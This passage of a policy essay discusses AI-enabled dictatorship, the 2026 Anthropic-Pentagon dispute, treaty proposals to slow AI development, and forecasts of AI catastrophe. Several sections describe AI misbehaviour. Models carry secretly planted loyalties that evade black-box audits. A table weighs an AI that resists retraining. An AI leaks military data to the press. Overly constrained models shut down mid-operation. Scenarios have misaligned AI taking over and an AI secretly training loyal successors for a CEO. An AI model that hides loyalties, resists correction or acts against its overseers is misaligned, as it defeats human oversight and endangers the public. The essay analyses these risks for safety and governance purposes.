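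Copying protects against damaged data, but AI systems' values might also change as they learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often restoring the systems to a version that the regime has thoroughly tested. For an important decision, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and check whether they agree. If some line of argument kept leading its AI systems astray, the regime could forbid them to think about it, and if it was frightened enough, it could halt all work on philosophy and technology.

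To stay in power, a regime that already dominated the world would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or organizing a rival of similar strength, so its surveillance wouldn't have to cover every private opinion. Its loyal AI systems could far outnumber its subjects, which would let it assign several to each person. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people, and any of those employees could have chosen not to report what they saw.

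A world dictator would also have an easier control problem than today's AI companies, which have little time for safety work because they are in a race. According to the three authors, AI of roughly human ability would be enough for lock-in, and a regime without competitors could use slow, expensive methods to make it safe.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption of dominance. Two hostile powers with AGI could keep threatening and undermining each other, and much of the table would no longer apply. Succession may also matter less than it seems. The paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, because most lose power in other ways. Stalin and Mao were exceptions, since both died in office. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important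 ever, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". But a regime doesn't have to last a million years to be a catastrophe, and one that was stable enough to last a few decades could add to its stability later.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on whether AI already helps autocrats comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with nearly three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition software and more cameras to go with it.

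It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how places responded to weather that makes protest more likely. Such weather led to less protest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Companies that won government contracts also produced about 49% more software in the next two years, some of it for commercial customers, so spending on repression helped to improve the AI that made repression easier.

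In a 2023 paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy this technology from China, and more so in years of unrest at home.

Facial recognition helps police identify people, but officers still have to make the arrests. The Chinese evidence therefore shows that AI can make a repressive state's staff more effective, but it can't show that AI could replace them. The contracts also predate AI agents that could do an official's job.

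### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic went to court over the two uses of AI that would do most to free a ruler from depending on other people. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without a human decision. It said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

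In March, after months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it, and President Trump banned it throughout the government.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and blocked both bans (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*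 (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

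Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone was planning to seize power, and a military has good reason not to let a contractor decide what it may do in a war. But Forethought hopes that contracts will limit what governments can do with AI, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon left Anthropic's terms unchanged but imposed a penalty that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even if the company wins, its limits will constrain the military only if the other suppliers insist on similar ones.

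### Obedience and misuse

People would struggle to build a dictatorship with a badly misaligned AI, because it wouldn't reliably follow their plans. An AI that did whatever its operators wanted would follow a bad plan as reliably as a good one. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether developers can avoid loss of control without making AI more useful to a tyrant.

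It may be possible in principle to build an AI that would not serve a dictatorship, because an AI aligned with everyone's interests would have nobody to oppress. In practice, the training methods that teach a model to be helpful and harmless can teach it other goals just as well, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safety training. Anyone who controls the model, including a government that can coerce its designers, can therefore redirect it.

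Whether a controlled AI would serve a dictator depends largely on whether its goals change when its operator's do. Suppose developers align an AI with an elected president who later decides to rule for life. Under what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment, the AI adapts to the president's new wishes and helps him. Under static alignment, it keeps its original goals and may refuse. But static alignment also preserves any mistakes the developers made at the start, which they may discover only after release. Developers who want to be able to correct an AI later therefore need it to be dynamic in at least some respects, but this could also let a usurper redirect it.

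### AI that refuses illegal orders

The same methods can also work against a usurper. Developers can train AI to refuse illegal orders much as they train it to refuse to help make a bomb. Interpretability tools that could find a goal the AI acquired by accident might also find a loyalty somebody planted. An AI soldier that reliably refused to fire on the legislature would be safer than a human one, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

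An AI could refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off or retrain it, which answers the objection that an AI that refuses its operators is harder to correct. Such an AI would be a sufficient safeguard if the operator could only try to persuade it. But an operator who can also retrain the AI can first remove its unwillingness to help and then give the order, so the safeguard depends on who can authorize retraining.

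| How the AI behaves | If its own goals are faulty | If its operator wants a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | operator can correct it | it helps |
| Refuses illegal orders, but lets the operator retrain it | operator can correct it | operator retrains it, then it helps |
| Refuses illegal orders, and accepts retraining only with several independent approvals | people can correct it, but more slowly | it refuses while the approvers stay independent |
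| Refuses illegal orders and resists retraining | people may be unable to correct it | it refuses, if its judgment is sound |

The third row looks like the best compromise. It turns a question about AI into an older one about checks and balances, though it doesn't remove the conflict. The approvers could be, for example, a court, a legislative committee and the developer. If a president could appoint all three, the arrangement would be equivalent to the second row. It also works only if developers can make an AI accept authorized retraining and refuse all other retraining, which nobody has yet shown for a highly capable system.

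Refusals can also do harm, as the appeals court saw. If military AI systems handled a million orders a day and wrongly refused one in 100,000, they would refuse ten legitimate orders a day, some perhaps in the middle of a battle. Forethought wants AI to go further and alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. By contrast, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats a model's secret leak of military data to the press as a sign of unreliability. Letting a model report through a channel the military had agreed to in advance would be much easier to defend than letting it choose whom to tell.

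### How well the safeguards would work

**Law-following AI.** An AI that follows the law would stop the crudest coups, but a would-be dictator may be able to change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already jailed many of the deputies who would have voted against the act. An AI trained only to follow the law would have had to decide whether the act was valid, and if it had wrongly accepted the act, it would have enforced the laws the cabinet went on to make. In an existing dictatorship, law-following AI would serve the dictator from the start.

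Forethought therefore adds more specific rules. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and large operations should need approval from several officers. It also suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any insurrection. This ban is easier to apply than constitutional law because the AI doesn't have to decide which government is rightful, although in a civil war it might still have trouble telling citizens from invaders.

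Questioning a model isn't a reliable way to find a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in small models. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, while a check of the training data flagged it. Forethought recommends that auditors also have access to the data, the code and the models' internal workings, and that several people review all the code. It also recommends that developers record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can check whether anyone has altered it since, though this can't reveal a loyalty that was there when training ended.

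Audits are likely to work best while people still do much of the development, because an insider has to get past colleagues who understand the work. As AI takes over the research, auditors will also have to rely on AI systems, which may be weaker than the systems being audited or come from the same suspect model family. Companies would do well to set up strict audits before then, while the people who might later want to evade them don't yet know it.

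**Shared access.** A superhuman political strategist would give a faction much less of an advantage if its rivals had one too. Forethought proposes making such planning abilities widely available, but putting weapons research under several government bodies and giving hacking abilities first to those who defend important systems. Anthropic did something like this with hacking abilities in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. That probably made a damaging attack less likely, but it also left a private company to decide who got protection first.

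Giving more people access to advanced AI makes a coup harder but theft or terrorism easier. Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous abilities with a limited number of people who don't answer to one another, such as auditors and legislators from different parties, and monitoring how they use them. This is sensible, but it depends on those people staying independent in the kind of emergency in which a leader would demand sole control.

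If three unrelated companies each supplied a third of an army's AI, a secret loyalty at one of them would compromise only that third. A third of the systems might still be enough for a coup if the rest stayed out of it, so the army would have to plan for its systems to stop each other. The companies would also have to be independent in how they develop their weapons, because if all three used one developer's AI to design them, a secret loyalty in that AI could reach the whole army.

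This safeguard conflicts with efforts to slow the race. In most versions of the precipice model, more teams mean a higher chance of disaster, and merging them would leave more time for safety. But Reeves got his chance in a merged project. Forethought advises governments against centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If they do centralize it, Forethought recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that no official in it have much power to act alone.

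## Whether governments can buy more time

Governments could slow the race without merging the competing projects by agreeing on limits that bind them all. The agreement would have to last long enough for people to solve the control problem, and each government would need ways to verify that the others were complying.

### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. It would ban training new models with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could still use most of today's AI.

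The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, the computation needed for a given level of capability would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A developer could then match today's largest legal training run with one too small to need approval. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much as two ordinary years of progress.

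The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, published a different plan in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the US and China agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion but let AI keep improving, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as good as the best human experts, keep it in guarded data centers and have huge numbers of copies work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives around 2040, though the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

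MacAskill makes a much smaller proposal in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. The US would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on issues such as AI safety, new weapons and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates.

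| | Halt | Plan A | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | large training runs, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored clusters of chips | rapid automated AI research, and AI above an agreed ceiling | all frontier development, for one month |
| Who enforces it | a council of the US and China, with a technical body under it | each government at home, with rivals watching and able to destroy new data centers | the US at home, and other countries that choose to pause |
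| How it ends | when alignment research has a record of success over years and experts agree on a method, perhaps after decades | around 2040, if alignment is solved | after a month, unless the delegates extend it |

A one-month pause would shrink the US lead only slightly, but it would barely help alignment research. It would mainly give politicians a definite moment to act. The panel would have a hard job, since Anthropic, METR and Cotra already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research. The panel might also rule too late if the intelligence explosion took only weeks, though MacAskill considers that speed very unlikely.

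The other two plans differ mainly on whether expert-level AI is safe enough to build. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. But their halt would leave most alignment research to people, who may need decades. Kokotajlo doubts that a complete shutdown would last, though he told 80,000 Hours that he might support one if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A. The history of arms control gives some reason for his doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

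### Checking that both sides comply

Most proposals concentrate on computing power, because frontier AI needs large amounts of it and inspectors can measure it more easily than ideas. Governments can control where AI chips go or build controls into the chips themselves, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A more detailed study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some of them with existing hardware.

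Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so governments could track new ones from the factory. They could trace chips already sold through sales records, electricity consumption and tip-offs. The Plan A team estimates that the US and China could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Smuggling is a serious obstacle because China can't prove to Washington that it isn't hiding smuggled chips if it doesn't know where they are. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

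Each country would then declare its data centers. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers, which are hard to hide. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give owners 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site. A cluster at that limit needs about a week to do 10^22 FLOP of training and nearly two years to do 10^24, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to break the ban by accident.

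Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, since the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. The halt would start with inspectors at the sites and switch to tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips once it was developed. Plan A relies on monitoring devices that would take one or two years to get ready. It estimates that they would initially cost less than $10 billion and then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, or $50–500 million for a $50 billion site.

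Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and protect any whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Kokotajlo doesn't trust occasional inspections, because a company could do a month of forbidden work between visits or pass it off as harmless alignment research. He wants research data centers to publish logs as they work, with customers' conversations kept private, so that rival companies and foreign experts can spot anything dangerous.

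That openness also gives every useful discovery to anyone with a hidden cluster. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict the spread of new algorithms instead, as they once did with military radar. Kokotajlo replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. He is right, but a published algorithm that let people build superintelligence cheaply would make all the inspections ineffective.

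Finally, governments would have to look for secret projects. The Plan A team considered a case in which China runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the secret project should fear the present race even more. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold, because the declared projects would have to stay under the ceiling while the secret one ignored it.

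Secret projects are a bigger problem for a halt than for Plan A. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep improving, and governments can set the pace to stay ahead of a hidden one. A halt stops the declared projects from improving, so its safety depends on how much a hidden project can do with its chips. If algorithms still improved threefold a year despite the research ban, after four years those chips would do the work of 81 times as many chips at the start of the halt.

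### What inspectors can't settle

Inspections can't reveal an idea that a researcher keeps to herself, or prove that nobody has a small secret cluster. Inspectors also can't measure whether a new method is safe. In an example Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours, a company in China develops AI that keeps learning on the job, which could make it far more capable but could also break the techniques that keep it aligned. Everyone can read about the work in the published logs, but the Chinese regulator considers it safe and the US government doesn't.

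Under Plan A, the two governments would argue, threaten each other with tariffs and, if one was frightened enough, destroy data centers. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it has no procedure for settling such disputes. Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. He hopes openness will help, since a company's rivals would have good reason to point out the risks.

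The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a procedure that mostly favors caution. A training run above 10^22 FLOP goes ahead only if both American and Chinese inspectors approve. But the limits have to get stricter as algorithms improve, and the need for both countries to agree makes that harder. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either country could restore the old one by refusing to consent.

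### If a deal collapses

If a pause fails, the race that follows can be faster than the one it stopped. Suppose governments agree to a pause in 2029, when a company is a year away from superintelligence, and the deal breaks down in 2033. By then the world might have ten times as much computing power. The remaining year of work would take about five weeks if research speeds up in proportion to computing power, or just under four months if it speeds up only with the square root. Alignment researchers would have had four extra years, but they would have much less time to notice and fix faults in the last and most dangerous stage.

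Kokotajlo's team has seen something like this about twice in its role-playing exercises. The players restricted computing power without monitoring the research itself, and made little progress on alignment because few people could work with the AI systems. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how likely this is, but real governments do abandon their predecessors' agreements.

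Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, suggests restricting new data centers while letting algorithms improve. If such a deal broke down, companies would have to build the data centers before they could race at full speed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy limits on computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms. More chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that have to write out their reasoning. Better algorithms would make any hidden cluster more dangerous, which is probably the biggest weakness of Davidson's proposal.

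Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving everyone else time to react. Their proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to stop a sudden breakout.

### Data centers that rivals can destroy

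Plan A would let computing power grow but make the growth reversible. Each country could destroy the other's new data centers, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, but the countries would agree to it in advance and design the data centers so that destroying them would kill as few people as possible.

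He suggests using two methods together. New American chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the US. Engineers might find a way around the codes, so each country would also build its new data centers within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's data centers, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Seizing them would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on Virginia.

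The threat to destroy a rival's data centers may not be believable, because a country that carried it out would expect to lose its own new data centers in return. Suppose Washington would lose 20 units from that retaliation, and 200 if China got superintelligence first and disaster followed. It would destroy the Chinese data centers only if it put the chance of disaster above 10%. If the economy came to depend on AI so much that Washington would lose 100 units from retaliation, the chance would have to be above 50%. The deterrent would weaken as the plan made everyone richer.

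Kokotajlo wants destroying the chips to be expensive, so that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute. He accepts that a government might call its rivals' bluff, and argues that even a deal that ended this way would have given regulators several years to learn. That is fair, but the government would be calling the bluff exactly when the accumulated chips were most dangerous, and destroying them wouldn't undo the progress in algorithms.

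The arrangement could also make a crisis worse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centers that are easy to destroy invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines can survive a first strike and still retaliate, so neither side has to hurry. A government that expected to lose its data centers soon might rush to start a forbidden training run. Friedman also objects that the plan ignores the host countries' own interests. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer in return for money and influence over AI. They would have considerable influence because they too could seize the data centers.

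### Whether enforcement would be oppressive

A police state could use inspectors who can find every large cluster of chips and question every leading AI researcher. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralized AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that a race is worse because it would probably leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also note that the US already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit misuse, they propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries.

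Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would protect well against dictatorship even if alignment were easy. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead wouldn't let anyone take over the world, and several companies could catch up. Publishing training methods would also make it much harder for a president or chief executive to secretly make an AI loyal to them.

Both replies compare a treaty with an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. That comparison is convincing if you expect an intelligence explosion soon, but someone who expects AI to improve slowly would see a large new inspection system built to prevent a danger decades away. The replies are also weaker for China, where inspectors would answer to a government that already watches its citizens closely and has no independent courts to restrain it. And in one of Kokotajlo's exercises, the players solved alignment, but the American president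 still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Plan A ends with power concentrated in AI instead. Once people were very sure that AI was aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give it final control over nuclear weapons and the other means of seizing power. Elected leaders would continue to make ordinary policy. Astral Codex Ten explains that an AI in that position could refuse to help with a coup. But if people were wrong about its alignment, they might have no way to correct it.

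Doing without a treaty might also lead to a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one by accident. The project's board decides whom its AI obeys. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board soon has a decisive strategic advantage. Unless other countries intervene quickly, the board governs the world in practice.

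The note argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments, rather than a company or a single state, to run the first project. The members would have fixed voting shares, because otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. They would also agree to renegotiate the rules after some years, when AI could help them design something better. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organization, took a similar approach.

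A democratic coalition fits badly with the halt and Plan A because it would exclude China, which both plans need as an equal partner. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders would then have more reason to steal the model or attack. It proposes offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty, but such a promise faces the commitment problem. Including China would make war easier to prevent, but it would also make it harder to protect the arrangement from authoritarian influence.

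### Where governments stand in December 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also promised a direct channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That channel could prevent a war if, for example, runaway American agents broke into a Chinese company, but it won't slow anyone's research. Friedman considers such hotlines and limited access to declared civilian data centers more realistic than Plan A. These measures could also lead to a stronger agreement. Scher and colleagues would introduce their own treaty in stages, starting with similar steps to build confidence.

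China may be getting more worried about losing control of AI. In July, Kokotajlo thought its leaders probably believed time was on their side and didn't take this risk very seriously. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes a deal a little easier to imagine, though it isn't a policy. That month, China's economic planning agency also said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Strict standards could delay new models, but the announcement set no limit on computing power or automated research.

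Governments at the United Nations agreed on November 21 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the rules, and it is undecided whether they will be binding. The rules would cover what armies may use, so they wouldn't slow AI development. If the major military powers accepted them, they might delay the moment when AI can win a war or suppress a population. The timetable is discouraging, because Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated at about the time the experts finish their draft.

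In the US, six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. (President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI.) Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On December 3 the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors might find a fault that delays a particular model, but none of these goals limits how fast a company may develop the next one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House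 is considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding accord would still improve safety checks more than it would slow the AI race.

Congress could do more. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and the newsletter *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Hearings alone would not slow AI development, and a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

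Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because Beijing would take an American proposal more seriously if Washington had already made some sacrifices. He suggested a fairly simple rule to 80,000 Hours. AI companies now spend perhaps half of their computing power on research and training, and the law could limit that share to 20%, leaving the rest for customers. Officials could enforce this by checking roughly what the data centers were doing, without having to understand the research. He guesses, without having studied it closely, that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. If full automation of AI research is two years away, that would delay it by eight months to two years. China might catch up slightly, but he expects its progress to slow too, since so much of it comes from copying American work.

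## What forecasters expect, and how the probabilities combine

Slowing AI progress by a year or two helps only if people can solve the control problem in that time and the slowdown doesn't itself lead to war or dictatorship. Forecasters have estimated the probabilities of many related events, but rarely of exactly these.

### Solving the control problem

The most direct forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and earn points for accuracy. In December 2024, the combined forecast of 211 people on its question *Will the control problem be solved* was a 1% chance that this would happen before anyone created "weak" AGI. The forecast had been 10% in April 2022, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a contest on the site.

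According to the essay, the question's answer counts as no even if people solve the control problem after AGI arrives but before superintelligence does, which is when most plans for automated alignment research would produce results. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected about 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. The 1% is therefore the chance of solving the problem before AGI, and the chance of solving it before superintelligence could be much higher.

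Forecasters on the site also gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If people almost certainly won't have solved control by the time AGI arrives, but will almost certainly survive the next five years, then failing to solve it early must usually be survivable. Perhaps imperfect control is good enough for a while, or an AI that escaped control would leave most people alive. The scoring may also push the number down, because forecasters can't collect points for correctly predicting their own extinction. Forecasters were much more pessimistic on a broader question, giving a 41% chance in April 2022 that a future with superintelligence would not be a good one.

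Two other Metaculus questions are directly about alignment. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* gave a 1% chance that it would do so by June 30, 2027. OpenAI set itself roughly that deadline in 2023 but later disbanded the team working on the problem, so the low forecast is unsurprising. The other question, Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), is about the share of experts who will consider the available techniques sufficient. The forecast was 29.8% in early 2025, 40.6% that September, and 19.8% by June 2026. Bad news about alignment might explain the fall, but with only 35 to 37 forecasters, a few people changing their minds might also explain it.

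### Extinction and disempowerment

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The median rose to 10% in the next survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*.

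These figures cover more than loss of control. The question doesn't specify a date or how AI would do the damage, so one respondent might count a permanent AI-backed dictatorship as disempowerment while another leaves it out. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that used stricter definitions. Its 169 participants, who included domain experts and superforecasters, spent months discussing their forecasts in teams and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar reports these medians.

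| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey. Without assuming AGI, the same respondents had given 2% and 0.225%, about a ninefold gap. Assuming AGI narrowed the gap only to sixfold, so the two groups disagreed mostly about what AGI would do once it existed, and much less about whether it would be developed.

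These forecasts predate ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected the previous summer. The superforecasters on that panel also expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation well before 2070. If superforecasters still think the same about what AGI would do, 1% is probably a better guide to their present view than 0.38%.

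Some people close to the technology are far more worried. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The Anthropic researcher in that headline put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Insiders may know things that superforecasters don't, but those who make headlines are the ones alarmed enough to speak out, so their views may not be typical of insiders.

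### War

Forecasts of a war between the United States and China over AI are harder to find. The nearest question in the 2022 tournament was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave this a 0.5% chance by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100.

That threshold is very high for a great-power war. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so even a repeat of it would not count. But the question also includes nuclear wars that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney's rough estimates imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, though many such confrontations would stop short of war. These figures are consistent with almost any estimate from about 1% to 15%.

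### A deal to slow down

In June 2026, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. In August 2025, 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* considered a looser condition, that both countries join any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and gave it a 16% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2035. AI researchers might welcome a deal, since more than half of those in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

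Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that its plan or something like it happens, according to 80,000 Hours. The Japanese company Timewell reports Plan A's estimates as 3–15% for the plan itself and 25–50% for a race at full speed, which Plan A considers the most likely path.

Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. On these numbers, the chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is between 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85). Any additional chance of avoiding catastrophe has to come from scenarios without such a deal, where he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people.

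Working for a deal that will probably fail could still be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Plan A is 60%, a figure invented to fit "more likely than not". Each ten-point increase in the chance of Plan A would then cut the overall chance of catastrophe by 4.5 points, because Plan A would lower the risk from 60% to 15%.

### A dictator who runs an AI company

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a story about a chief executive who has his company's AI secretly train its successors to be loyal to him. The government later takes away his formal powers, but by then the AI is working for him. He takes power without a coup, because the AI boosts his popularity and undermines his rivals until the president is a figurehead.

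The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimates a 2–20% chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI doesn't take over. The chance is higher if rule by a small group also counts. Since the estimate covers only company heads, the chance of dictatorship from any source, including presidents, must be higher still.

The story requires developers to be good at giving an AI goals but bad at finding out what goals it has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. Someone who can't inspect an AI's goals can't easily know whether he gave it the ones he intended. This might deter a cautious usurper, but people who try to seize power are not always cautious.

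A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that subtle political manipulation could multiply a CEO's odds of taking over by more than ten. If those odds started at one in a thousand, a tenfold increase would raise them to only about 1%. The commenter calls this a low-confidence guess, and it doesn't cover the scenario's other possible route, a coup by robots with hidden loyalties.

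### Combining the three risks

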